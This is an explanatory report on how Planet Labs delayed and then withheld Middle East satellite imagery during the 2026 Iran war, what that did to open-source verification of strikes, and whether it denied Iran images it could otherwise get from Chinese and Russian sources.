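# Planet Labs' satellite image delays and the checking of claims in the 2026 Iran war

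## How satellite images are used to check claims in a war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, and Iran struck back at American bases and other targets around the Persian Gulf. Outsiders could see little of the war because Iran had cut its people off from the internet, Gulf states were arresting people who filmed strikes, and many reporters had left the Pentagon months before. Commercial satellite images provided some of the missing information. Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, supplied a large share of them until 6 March, when it began to hold back new images of the region.

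Iran's blackout was harsher than the one during the twelve-day war of 2025. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told NPR that Iranians posted widely about the bombing in that war, and that restrictions came only towards its second week. In 2026, the blackout was already in force, following the winter's protests, when the bombing began. Qatar's interior ministry announced in early March that it had arrested more than 300 people for filming and for spreading "misleading" information, and police in Abu Dhabi reported 375 arrests. Much of the Pentagon press corps had left the building the previous autumn, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that reporters pledge not to solicit information outside press briefings. Videos still came out of Iran, but often through pro-government Telegram channels, so the people supplying the evidence tended to have a stake in what it showed.

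Journalists and researchers check claims about events in a war against material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, videos and maps. This is called open-source verification, and how well it works depends a good deal on which satellites passed overhead and when.

### Resolution, revisit rate, archive and tasking

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means a sharper image. A camera that captures fine detail usually photographs a narrow strip of ground. The revisit rate is how often a satellite fleet photographs the same place. Finished images go into an archive, which customers can search by place and date. Tasking means ordering a satellite to photograph a chosen place.

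Planet runs fleets of both kinds. Its small Dove satellites scan the land continuously, without anyone placing an order. According to Planet's technical documentation, they have photographed nearly all of the Earth's land nearly every day since 2017, at 3 metres per pixel. They work only in daylight, and clouds spoil many images. NPR reports that the company has around 150 satellites, while Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports more than 200. Planet (2026) announced that eighteen more Doves had reached their launch site in August.

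Planet has 15 SkySat satellites for closer views. Its *SkySat* page lists 50-centimetre pixels and up to ten visits a day to any one place, but each pass covers a strip less than 6 kilometres wide, and someone has to choose where to point the camera. The newer Pelican satellites have the same pixel size. Nine were in orbit after the company's first launch of 2026, according to Exterra JSC's *Three AI-Enabled High-Resolution Imaging Satellites Expand Sovereign Intelligence Network* (2026). Planet's *Pelican Overview* states that a customer who orders a picture of a single point receives a square of 5 by 5 kilometres, and that other customers can get the full frame from the archive. One client's order may therefore produce an archived picture that a newsroom wants weeks later.

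Planet's main American competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), sells sharper images from fewer satellites. It advertises ten satellites, with a resolution of 30 centimetres at best, up to 15 visits a day to the same place, and data on the ground as little as 15 minutes after collection. The European manufacturer Airbus has two Pléiades Neo satellites, also with a resolution of 30 centimetres. On its *30 cm very high-resolution imagery* page, Airbus advertises a daily visit to any point on Earth and a capacity of a million square kilometres a day. These are the sellers' figures for capacity, and actual coverage of a particular town on a particular day depends on orders and weather.

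Images from Sentinel-2, a group of satellites in the European Union's Copernicus programme, are free and open to all users (European Commission, 2026). Their pixels are 10, 20 or 60 metres wide, depending on the band of light, according to the data centre EODC. If the sky is clear, two satellites can image the same place every five days, or every two to three days at middle latitudes (European Space Agency (ESA), *Sentinel-2 Mission Guide*). A third satellite adds images until the end of 2026, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*.

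An ordinary car, 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, covers 8.1 square metres of ground. Dividing that by the area of one pixel gives the number of pixels the car can fill.

| Width of one pixel | Satellites | Car's length and width, in pixels | Pixels the car fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | Vantor's sharpest, Pléiades Neo | 15 × 6 | 90 |
| 0.5 m | SkySat, Pelican | 9 × 3.6 | about 32 |
| 3 m | Planet's daily Doves | 1.5 × 0.6 | 0.9 |
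| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | 0.45 × 0.18 | 0.08 |

At a resolution of half a metre, a car appears as a small oblong, and an analyst can count the vehicles in a yard and tell a car from a lorry. At 3 metres, a car is at most a speck that differs in colour from its surroundings. The Doves' cameras are slightly coarser than that. ESA's *PlanetScope and SkySat* infographic gives their native resolution as 3.7 to 4 metres, so a car fills little more than half a pixel. In a Sentinel-2 image, a car fills a twelfth of a pixel and cannot be distinguished from the road.

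Coarser images show buildings much better than smaller objects. A warehouse measuring 40 by 20 metres covers 3,200 pixels when each pixel is half a metre wide, about 89 at 3 metres and 8 at 10 metres. Eight pixels are enough to show that a large roof is gone, but hardly enough to show what destroyed it.

### From a video to a finding

Suppose a Telegram channel posts a clip of a burning building and says a missile hit a barracks on Tuesday night. An investigator first checks the location. She picks out fixed features in the clip, such as a water tower, a bend in the road or the line of the hills behind, and looks for the same arrangement in a satellite image of the town. Jeffrey Lewis, who teaches global security at Middlebury College, told NPR that satellite imagery "lets us put a pin in a place." Older images still work for locating a video and mapping the terrain, according to Carlos Gonzalez,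 head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). If nothing in the named town matches, the clip may come from another place or another war, and the check can stop there. If several clips lead to the same spot, they probably show one event.

Once investigators have identified the location, they compare satellite images from before and after the reported strike, looking for missing roofs, craters, rubble and scorch marks. The earlier image is as important as the later one because it can show whether the building was already damaged.

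Reporters at the *Washington Post* checked pictures published by Iran that purported to show damage at sites controlled by the United States and its partners. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they laid the Iranian pictures over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and over lower-resolution ones from Copernicus. The comparison suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine and let the reporters identify damage to individual structures, including early-warning radars.

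The same two images also narrow down when the strike happened, because every Planet image file name includes the date and time of capture. If the barracks is intact in an image from 10 a.m. on Tuesday and in ruins in one from 10 a.m. on Wednesday, it was destroyed within those 24 hours, which is consistent with the channel's account. If the usable images were five days apart, they could not rule out either a claim that the strike happened on Tuesday or a rival claim that it happened on Thursday.

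Occasionally, by luck, the window between two satellite images is very short. On 7 February 2021, a flood in the Indian state of Uttarakhand killed dozens of people and swept away two hydroelectric stations. Early reports blamed a collapsing glacier, but NASA (2022) describes how two images from Planet's daily fleet, taken 27 minutes apart, showed a landslide in progress and the destruction of one of the power stations, identifying the landslide as the cause. Investigators of a strike can seldom count on images so close together. They usually start with the window between the available images and narrow it with other evidence, such as when the first video appeared online or the direction of the shadows in it.

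The last step is to compare the visible damage with the claim. An image may show more damage than was reported, such as six craters where a single missile was claimed, or less, such as one burnt shed at a base said to be flattened. In early March CNN published a Planet image of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack. The *New York Times* then published a preliminary survey of damage to American military sites across the Gulf. In both cases outsiders could use the images to check an official account that was still incomplete, or to report damage it had not yet covered.

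The most important limit of satellite images is that damage alone does not show who fired. After a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war, satellite images showed that a precision weapon had struck the building, but GIJN reports that investigators needed videos to identify the type of missile before they could argue about whose it was. Images can sometimes narrow the list of suspects. Emily Tripp, the director of the conflict monitor Airwars, told Columbia Journalism Review that Planet's pictures had helped her organisation identify the Israeli vehicles probably responsible for the attack that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah in southern Lebanon in 2023.

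A satellite photograph cannot show how many people died or who they were. That information comes from hospitals, families, officials and witnesses, whom a blackout cuts off. A photograph also does not normally show whether a building was in use or what the attacker believed was inside. A lack of visible damage is weak evidence that nothing was hit, because a small warhead can go through a roof and leave a hole narrower than a 3-metre pixel. A missile launcher can also go unseen if it arrives after one satellite pass and leaves before the next. Darkness and smoke block the view of ordinary cameras, but radar satellites can work through both.

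### Why newsrooms relied on Planet

Vantor and Airbus both sell sharper pictures than Planet does. Planet's advantage was its Doves, satellites that photograph places without waiting for a customer to ask. If a strike hits a town that no customer was interested in the day before, a fleet that waits for orders may have no recent picture of it, while Planet's archive probably has one from the previous morning or the last clear one. Christoph Koettl, a visual investigations journalist at the *New York Times*, also pointed to this coverage, telling BBC Verify that Planet photographs "almost every place on Earth once a day" (Murphy, *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*). He said the free European images were blurrier and that he could not make out vehicles in them.

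Reporters could also use the two fleets together. If they noticed a change in the daily images, they could look for or order a SkySat picture of the same spot. Logan Williams of Bellingcat told Columbia Journalism Review that the coverage and frequency of Planet's images helped his team find new stories as well as check existing claims. For instance, the team could follow ships smuggling stolen grain, whose crews often hide or falsify their position on tracking systems. Planet's images were also available to more newsrooms, since Vantor has contracts with fewer news organisations.

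The verification gap is the time between a claim about an event and the moment outsiders can check it independently. In normal conditions, Planet kept it short. The company aims to publish its daily images within a day of capture, according to *What Is Expected Total Time From Capture to Availability for PSScene Imagery?* (Ackerman, 2024), a note on its support site. If a missile lands just after the day's pass, the next picture comes about 24 hours later and may take up to another day to appear, so under a clear sky the gap should be two days at most. Tasking a satellite to photograph a specific place can shorten it. In a 2025 reply to a question from LilianK on the company's forum, a Planet community manager wrote that SkySat customers are promised delivery within 24 hours of capture and often get their images within six. A first, unpolished version is typically ready after two hours. The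 release delays that Planet introduced in March, first four days and then fourteen, were very long by comparison.

News organisations are only a small part of Planet's customer base. Planet lists government agencies and companies in agriculture, forestry, finance, education and intelligence among its customers. Columbia Journalism Review adds insurers, commodity traders and researchers. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business.

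Like reporters, aid organisations use satellite images when they cannot reach a place. Magnus Corfixen, Oxfam's humanitarian lead, told BBC Verify that his staff could not visit the water systems they were supporting in Gaza, so they used satellite images to see which were still working and which had been destroyed. Murphy reports that Oxfam used those reviews to decide what equipment to transport into the territory.

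## What was withheld, and when

Planet changed its rules for images of the region four times between March and July 2026. It tightened them on 6 March, 9 March and 4 April, and reopened the archive in early July.

| Date | Planet's rule | Area | Customers who kept immediate access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 96-hour release delay | Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones, but not Iran | Authorised government users |
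| 9 March | 14-day release delay | The same area, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Not stated in the published parts of the notice |
| 4 April | Indefinite withholding of images taken since 9 March | Most of the Middle East | "Core customers", according to Planet's chief executive |
| Early July | About 250,000 withheld images restored | The same region, with some restrictions remaining | Unclear |

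### Four days, then fourteen

Planet sent its first notice to customers on Friday 6 March, a week into the war. New images of the "Gulf States and adjacent conflict zones (not including Iran)" would enter the archive only after 96 hours, according to an AFP story carried by Al-Monitor (2026). TRT World (2026) gives the same wording and date. A *Washington Post* report, reprinted by The Spokesman-Review as *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, lists "the Gulf States, Iraq, Kuwait, and adjacent conflict zones". The *Post* describes Iran as an addition Planet made the following week, so both versions leave Iran out of the first notice. The delay did not apply to authorised government users. Planet called the measure temporary and said it was meant to protect people on the ground.

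Some images of Iran nevertheless seem to have disappeared that day. *The Economist*, whose analysis Hvylya summarised, reported that on 6 March an anonymous researcher could no longer find images of the Iranian coast that he had viewed a day earlier. That coast faces the Gulf states across a narrow sea, so a restricted zone drawn around the Gulf could easily have included part of it. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, but it matters because Planet had announced a delay only for new images, and these had already been available.

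Sources date the second notice to three different days. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) quotes a note to customers, supplied by a Planet spokesperson, and dates it to 9 March. Bryan-Low and Roulette (2026) also reported, in Reuters' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, that Planet told customers on Monday the 9th. Arana (2026) reported in AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* that Planet announced the change on Tuesday the 10th. Columbia Journalism Review gives 11 March, which must be too late, since Reuters and AFP had published the news by then. Customers probably heard on the 9th and the public on the 10th.

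The new delay was 14 days and covered "all of Iran and nearby allied bases", as well as the Gulf states and existing conflict zones. In practice the area was larger than that wording might suggest. Arana reported that the newest Planet images available for a zone running from Egypt to the Gulf states, Turkey and Djibouti dated from 6 March. Turkey and Djibouti both host American forces, so the delay may have covered them as "nearby allied bases".

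Those 6 March images also show how briefly the four-day rule operated. If Planet photographed Kuwait just after the first notice, the picture was due out on 10 March. Planet had already announced the longer delay by then, so hardly any images can have come out after exactly four days. Planet also did not apply the 14-day rule to images already in its archive. If it had, the newest images available on 10 March would have dated from 24 February, before the war began.

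Planet told Reuters that the extension was also temporary. It told customers that it would resume standard service once "safety and security conditions permit", according to CBS News, and it told the *Post* that the decision was its own. During the war in Gaza, Planet had delayed images of the territory for 30 days rather than 14, according to AFP, though that restriction covered a far smaller area.

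It is less clear which customers had to wait. The passages that news organisations quoted from the second notice mention no exemptions. Planet told Reuters that it aimed to limit "uncontrolled distribution" of the images, which would be consistent with continued access for government users. Hvylya reports that some business-intelligence clients were furious about the change, so at least some commercial customers were affected.

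### Indefinite withholding from 4 April

On Saturday 4 April, Planet emailed its customers again, according to Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, a Reuters report. Planet said it would now withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely, at the US government's request, and expected to do so until the war ended. The email referred to a "designated Area of Interest", but Planet would not tell BBC Verify how far this extended. Murphy therefore checked what BBC Verify could still open through Planet's customer portal, and found that the restrictions seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) describes the area as the entire Middle East, but the BBC's "most" is safer because it is based on a check of the portal. Customers could still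 get images of places outside the zone as before, The Wire (2026) reports.

The withholding was also retroactive, and sources disagree by a day about where it began. According to Shakil, Planet withheld images dating back to 9 March. Columbia Journalism Review puts the cutoff at 8 March, local time, and notes that many outlets expected the last available images to be from 9 March. Time zones probably explain the difference. Satellite operators usually record times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and midnight UTC at the start of 9 March was 5 p.m. on 8 March in San Francisco and 3.30 a.m. on 9 March in Tehran. If so, the last images of Iran that customers could routinely get were taken in daylight on 8 March.

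Planet replaced routine access with what it called managed distribution. It would consider requests case by case and release images for urgent, "mission-critical" needs or in the public interest, if they posed no safety risk. Planet told Murphy that this arrangement would last until the danger had passed. A newsroom could still get an image of a strike, but it had to know what to ask for and Planet had to agree. It could no longer browse the daily images for damage that nobody had reported.

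Other customers had much better access. On a call with investors on 4 June, Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, complained that people had mischaracterised the policy. "All our core customers continue to have access in that area, straight away," he said, according to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). He added that most customers still had access to data, that the company was concerned about publication, and that it gave media clients images as needed where this raised no security problem.

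Altagrove does not report whom Marshall counted as a core customer. Going by revenue, he probably meant defence and intelligence agencies, which brought in $94.2 million in the quarter, against $17 million from commercial customers and $16 million from civil government. His description is hard to reconcile with Murphy, who wrote in April that images taken after 9 March were no longer routinely available to Planet's clients. But BBC Verify was using a media client's account, while Marshall was describing the whole business. If both were right, Planet withheld images indefinitely mainly from newsrooms and other customers outside that core, while still supplying core customers with fresh images of the same places.

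Planet's satellites kept photographing the region throughout the restriction. SatNews, a trade publication, reports that Planet still received and stored the images but changed the software customers use to reach its archive, so that customers who searched for the images found a notice that the data had been withheld. Because Planet had kept the images, it was later able to restore months of them at once.

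### When a customer could see an image from 10 March

Suppose one of Planet's Dove satellites photographed Kuwait City and Tehran on the morning of 10 March. The table shows when an ordinary customer, such as a newspaper, could have found each picture in the archive under each rule.

| Rule | Kuwait City | Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | By 11 March | By 11 March |
| 96-hour delay | 14 March | By 11 March, because Iran was outside the area |
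| 14-day delay | 24 March | 24 March |
| Indefinite withholding | Early July | Early July |

Planet extended its 96-hour delay the day before the satellite took these pictures, so the longer delay applied to them. They were due in the archive on 24 March, and a customer searching for them in the last week of that month should have found them. Planet's indefinite withholding covered them from 4 April. They were available again by 4 July, 116 days after the satellite took them.

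An image taken on 25 March would have been due for release on 8 April, four days after Planet ended routine access, so most customers could not have seen it until July.

This account assumes that in April Planet withdrew images it had already released. The published parts of the email do not mention removing any, but the dates strongly suggest it. Under the 14-day delay, images taken up to 21 March should have been released by 4 April. Planet made the withholding retroactive to 9 March, so it covered thirteen days of images that should already have been in the archive. A cutoff of 22 March would have been enough to stop further releases.

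BBC Verify's experience supports this. Murphy, whose team used the portal, wrote that images after 9 March were "no longer" routinely available. The restoration in July also began with images from 9 March, which would make little sense if customers had never lost access to the first thirteen days' worth. Planet almost certainly withdrew those images from routine access. It is not known whether Planet also asked customers to stop using copies they had already downloaded.

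### Vantor and the other companies

Only Planet imposed the two-week delay on images from the Middle East, while Vantor restricted who could have them. Some of the coverage in March dealt with the two companies together, which can make the delay seem common to both. Arana, for example, wrote that both companies "now delay or block" images from the region.

Vantor told reporters that in a conflict it may limit who can order new images or buy existing ones. These controls can apply where American, NATO and other allied forces are operating, and in areas that an adversary is actively targeting. In March it confirmed that it was applying them to "parts of the Middle East", but did not name the parts. Unlike a delay, the controls may let approved customers get images immediately while refused customers still have no access after a fortnight. The controls can also cover the pre-war images that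 investigators use for comparison, whereas Planet left its own pre-war images in its archive.

Vantor had stricter rules for the press long before 2026. It told the *Post* that it had never shared images of American, NATO or allied forces with news outlets. Newsrooms could therefore expect few images from Vantor of an Iranian strike on an American base in Kuwait, whatever its policy on Iran.

Accounts differ on whether Vantor kept supplying journalists with images of Iran itself. In March, the company told the *Post* that it would not delay images of Iran and other parts of the Middle East that it distributed through its News Bureau, a programme for journalists. It told CBS News that it was proactively providing such images to journalists around the world. In May, Columbia Journalism Review reported that Vantor had released some sharp images to the media at large since the start of the war,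 mostly of damage to Iranian sites. It added that Vantor's "one-off releases from the Gulf" had stopped within days of an early March blog post praising the wide availability of images.

These accounts are compatible if "the Gulf" means the Gulf states, where the allied bases are, and Vantor kept releasing images of Iran. They are also compatible if Vantor stopped its general releases but kept supplying members of the News Bureau. None of the three reports gives the number of images of Iran that Vantor released after March, so outsiders have not been able to check its assurance against what it did.

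Vantor told Reuters in April that the US government had not contacted it, although Planet's email described a request to all satellite imagery providers. Among the smaller American sellers, BlackSky declined to comment to Columbia Journalism Review, and Iceye, Satellogic and Capella Space did not reply.

The European company Airbus said that it complied with sanctions and export controls but would not otherwise discuss its policy on the region. At least some of its images of sensitive sites reached the press. The Pioneer's *Satellite images reveal Iran war damage* carries an Associated Press analysis, based on an Airbus image from 15 March, of damage at Al Dhafra, an air base in Abu Dhabi that typically hosts about 2,000 American troops. Planet would have withheld an image of the same base from the same day until 29 March, then withdrawn it on 4 April. Vantor, by its own account, would not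 have given one to a news outlet at all.

### What has applied since July

Planet restored access in the first days of July. The earliest dated report, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), appeared in Russian on the evening of 4 July and puts the number of restored images at about 250,000. Israel National News, citing BBC News, gives the same figure and describes them as high-resolution images from 9 March onwards. The total averages roughly 2,100 images for each day of the withholding. BBC News used the images to examine damage to Iranian military sites.

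In March and April, reporters could quote Planet's messages to customers about the changes. Neither Israel National News nor SatNews quotes any such message about the July restoration, and SatNews says the company lifted the restrictions "quietly". Their accounts do not make clear whether new images went back to appearing within a day or Planet kept a shorter delay.

Some restrictions appear to have continued. On 9 July, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* investigation into limits on high-resolution images from the leading American companies. It lists gaps over Iran and its neighbours, as well as Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California. This account came through another broadcaster's summary, and the investigation may describe conditions before Planet reopened its archive. In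 late August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still treated the restrictions as a current problem for reporters covering Iran and Gaza, although it opens with the events of March.

A Planet image of a Saudi airport suggests that the company was not applying a strict 14-day delay in every case in September. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) includes the image, which Reuters distributed. The caption dates it to 18 September, and the file name carries the date 30 September. A strict 14-day delay would have held it until 2 October. Either Planet was no longer applying that delay to the airport or it had made an exception. The twelve-day gap does not show that Planet had set a shorter delay, because Reuters may have had no use for the picture until then.

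The clearest evidence of a general easing comes from Apollo Mapping, which resells images from several companies, including Planet, Vantor and Airbus. In its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* of 6 October, it told customers that they might have run into "no-go security zones" over the past six months, where it could not deliver high-resolution images or elevation models. Most were in the Middle East, with some in Europe and North America, which fits the earlier report of gaps over Crete and California. The company wrote that the zones had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks as tensions eased. It still asked customers to send their area of interest so it could check what was deliverable, which implies that some zones remained. It did not specify whose restrictions had eased.

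A run of articles in November and early December goes back to a single source, an opinion piece and video by the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, which the *New York Times* published on 11 November. The articles could give the impression that the restrictions had tightened again. Abdel-Ghani summarised the video on 12 November as revealing "new pressures" on satellite companies. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) followed on 29 November, and Euronews' Hungarian-language *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) the next day. NEWSru.co.il published *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) on 2 December, under a present-tense headline about companies restricting images of the Middle East.

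None of these articles identifies a new notice to customers, a new starting date or a newly restricted area. They repeat that Planet acted at the government's request, that officials feared Iran would use the images for targeting, and that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. That plan could lead to tighter control in future, but it is not a restriction now in force. Militarnyi, however, reports that Planet had "partially restored" access to images of the Middle East by the time Ballinger and Toombs prepared their piece.

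Militarnyi does not specify whether "partially" refers to places that remain closed, a remaining delay or limits on the sharpest images. As of early December 2026, most of the images that Planet withheld in the spring are back in its archive, and there is no sign that it has resumed withholding images indefinitely. American companies still appear to restrict high-resolution images of some places, but over a smaller area than in the spring. Planet has not said publicly which places these are or how long new images of them take to appear.

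## The case for holding images back, and whether it denied Iran anything

Planet said it delayed its images because Iran might use them to attack people. In its notice of 9 March, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026), the company said it did not want adversaries to use them against "allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians". Iran would not have to be a customer to get them. The "uncontrolled distribution" that Planet mentioned to Bryan-Low and Roulette might give adversaries unintended access. A subscriber might publish a picture, resell it or lose control of an account.

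Vantor made a similar argument, and added that its images needed tighter control because they are sharper and more precisely located. An analyst can read a building's coordinates off a precisely located image and programme them into a missile. In Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran's use of commercial satellite photos* (2026), Vantor said it wanted to avoid inadvertently increasing the risks to civilians and to American, allied or partner forces.

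Iran had good reason to want these images. Todd Harrison, a former US Air Force captain now at the American Enterprise Institute, told Murphy that Iran had limited satellite surveillance of its own and so relied heavily on Russia, China and "whatever imagery they can acquire from commercial providers". Iran had launched 26 satellites since 2005, of which 13 still worked in early March, according to the institute's count in Defense One's *The US says it destroyed Iran's space command* (2026). Only three of those were in the name of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), whose aerospace force operates missiles. Iran was already taking steps to lease or buy satellite services in 2016, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report from that year cited in Duke University's *Are commercial satellites used for intelligence-gathering in attack planning targetable?* (2021).

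Harrison said that Western commercial images would be "enormously valuable" to Iran, both for striking targets and for assessing the results. A delay affects these two uses differently. Targeting means choosing what to hit and locating it. Damage assessment means checking whether the weapon worked, and so whether to fire again. After Iranian missiles struck al-Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, Planet released images taken within hours of the attack, which showed everyone, including Iran, where the missiles had landed.

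### How quickly an image goes out of date

An image of a ship at sea is out of date almost at once. At 15 knots, a ship covers about 28 kilometres an hour. Planet commonly delivers SkySat images six hours after the satellite passes, by which time the ship could be anywhere within 167 kilometres of where it was photographed. After a day, the radius is 667 kilometres. Planet's normal service was already too slow for aiming at a moving ship, so a delay of four or fourteen days denied Iran little it could have used for that purpose. A ship that spends a week in port is easier to hit, as a parked aircraft is.

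Of all the possible targets, parked aircraft were the ones the 14-day delay could protect most. Aircraft can leave within minutes, but they return to the same few parking areas. A tanker aircraft in this morning's picture may still be there tonight, while a picture from two weeks ago shows only where tankers tend to park. The older picture is still useful to an attacker with enough missiles to cover the whole area.

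An image from last year shows the position of a fixed radar as well as one from this morning does, and much of what Iran attacked was fixed. An Associated Press investigation, published by Ynetnews as *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), documents more than 115 missile and drone strikes on 26 sites. The Space Review lists missile-defence radars in the United Arab Emirates and Jordan among the targets, along with satellite communication terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. Former senior intelligence and military officials told PBS in March, in a broadcast carried by SCETV, that Iran had been photographing American bases for many years and did not need Russian intelligence to attack static targets. Planet's pre-war images stayed in its archive throughout, so its restrictions could not hide a building that was already standing in February. Recent images are more useful for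 attacking military radars that travel by road.

Damage assessment usually has to be quick. If Iran planned to attack a base again on Thursday, it needed to know by Wednesday whether Tuesday's missiles had hit. Otherwise it could waste a missile on a destroyed target or leave a working radar alone. Images delayed by four or fourteen days would have arrived too late for that decision. An old image still has some value, though, when the damage takes a long time to repair. If a radar will take a year to replace, an attacker who sees it destroyed in a two-week-old image can still conclude that it doesn't need to be hit again.

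Iran could get a rough idea of the damage from its strikes without any American company. On 27 March, the day news broke of an attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, European satellite images showed apparent damage to an aircraft parking area there, according to The Aviationist's *Iranian Attack on Prince Sultan Air Base Reportedly Struck U.S. KC-135s* (2026). A KC-135 tanker is about 41 metres long, so it spans four pixels in Europe's free Sentinel-2 images and more than 80 at half-metre resolution. The Sentinel-2 images can show a large burnt patch, but not whether a scorched tanker could fly again.

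### Iran's Chinese sources

The most detailed account of where Iran got satellite images is a mid-April *Financial Times* report, carried by The Irish Times as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). According to leaked Iranian military documents cited in the report, the IRGC's Aerospace Force acquired a satellite called TEE-01B in late 2024, after its launch from China. Timestamped lists of coordinates, satellite images and an analysis of the orbit showed that Iranian commanders had used it to watch American bases. They took pictures before and after strikes in March, which could serve both targeting and damage assessment.

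The seller, Earth Eye Co, advertises "in-orbit delivery", in which a foreign customer takes control of a satellite once it is in space. Kyiv Post's *Iran Used Chinese Satellite to Target US Bases, Investigation Finds* says the satellite photographed bases in Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Bahrain and Iraq, among other places. Beijing dismissed the account as untrue, according to a Reuters story in Prothom Alo, *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases*. Duveiller (2026), a study for the French institute IFRI, also describes both uses of the satellite, but it cites the *Financial Times* and so adds little independent support. It also says the satellite's declared purpose was civilian, including agriculture and disaster management, and names a different Chinese company, Chang Guang, as the manufacturer.

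Iran had a free source of images in MizarVision, a Hangzhou company that uses AI to analyse satellite images. Breaking Defense reports that on 30 January, a month before the war, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* published the firm's detailed pictures of the American build-up. In late February MizarVision posted annotated images of Prince Sultan Air Base on social media, where anyone with an account could see them. They marked seven E-3 Sentry radar planes and more than a dozen KC-135 tankers, according to a letter that the House Select Committee on China (2026) sent to Hegseth on 13 April.

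MizarVision does not disclose which satellites took its pictures. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, argued in the letter that they probably came from Airbus. He relied on a simulation of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours, which tested whether each was in position, could point its camera at the base and had enough daylight. In the simulation, at least one satellite could have taken the image during two daily windows of roughly ten hours. That is most of the daylight in Saudi Arabia in late February, so the simulation ruled out little. It showed that Airbus could have taken the image, but the letter includes no equivalent simulation for other Western companies. Airbus told Defense One that the allegations were false and that the letter contained many inaccuracies.

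If Moolenaar was right about a Western source, MizarVision is the best evidence for Planet's worry about uncontrolled distribution. A firm with no declared link to Iran's armed forces could obtain a Western image, label the aircraft in it and publish it. A person in China's private defence industry told the *Washington Post*, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that MizarVision analysed publicly available Western images but had no real-time access to American ones. If so, a release delay by an American company would also delay when its images reached MizarVision and, through it, Iran.

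On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes a different accusation against each:

| Firm | What the State Department accuses it of |
|---|---|
| MizarVision | Publishing open-source images that detailed US military activity |
| Earth Eye | Providing satellite images to Iran during the war |
| Chang Guang | Photographing US and allied military sites in response to Iranian requests |

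The notice does not accuse MizarVision of dealing directly with Iran's armed forces, mention the sale of a satellite in its entry for Earth Eye, or link any image to a particular strike. The legal basis for sanctioning Chang Guang is broad, since it covers activity that merely "poses a risk" of contributing to Iran's arms. Chang Guang had been under American sanctions since December 2023, and the State Department says it had earlier supplied the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, with images for attacks on American forces. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* calls the new measures vague and unlikely to have any practical effect.

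Events in the summer suggest that the delays did not cut Iran off from detailed images. On 17 July, Iranian missiles hit a housing area at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers. US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. The officials would not name the firms and did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Beijing denied that Chinese companies supply Iran with such material. Within days, though, Iran published pictures of the damage. Whatever their source, they were more detailed than the commercial images the *Journal* had used for its own analysis.

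### Russian images and the attack on Prince Sultan

Reports of Russian help began in the first days of the war. Bertrand, Sciutto and colleagues reported for CNN, in *Russia is aiding Iran's war effort*, that Russia was giving Iran the locations and movements of American troops, ships and aircraft. They cited people familiar with US intelligence, one of whom said much of the material was satellite imagery. If such images arrived quickly, they would be more useful against ships and aircraft than anything in Planet's archive.

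In April Reuters described a more detailed Ukrainian intelligence assessment. According to the version of the story in the Arizona Daily Star, the assessment counted at least 24 Russian satellite surveys between 21 and 31 March, covering 46 sites in 11 countries, and found that Iran attacked military bases within days of a survey. Ukraine has an interest in tying Russia to attacks on Americans. The timing is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a base under repeated attack will be hit within days of almost any date. Iran had already attacked Prince Sultan on 1 March and again about two weeks later, before the strike of 27 March.

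CNN reported in September that two US officials said Russian satellites had played a "vital role" in that last strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*. CNN's own analysis of tracking data showed Russian satellites, including radar satellites, passing over several targets shortly before Iran attacked them. UNN's *Спутники РФ могли помочь Ирану уничтожить американский самолёт E-3 Sentry* reports that 14 had flown over the base two days before the strike, but that CNN found no proof their data reached Iran. Imaging satellites regularly cross the same places, so the figure of 14 would be more informative if compared with the count for an ordinary day. The claim that Russia passed images to Iran is well supported, but the evidence that those images guided this strike comes mainly from unnamed officials.

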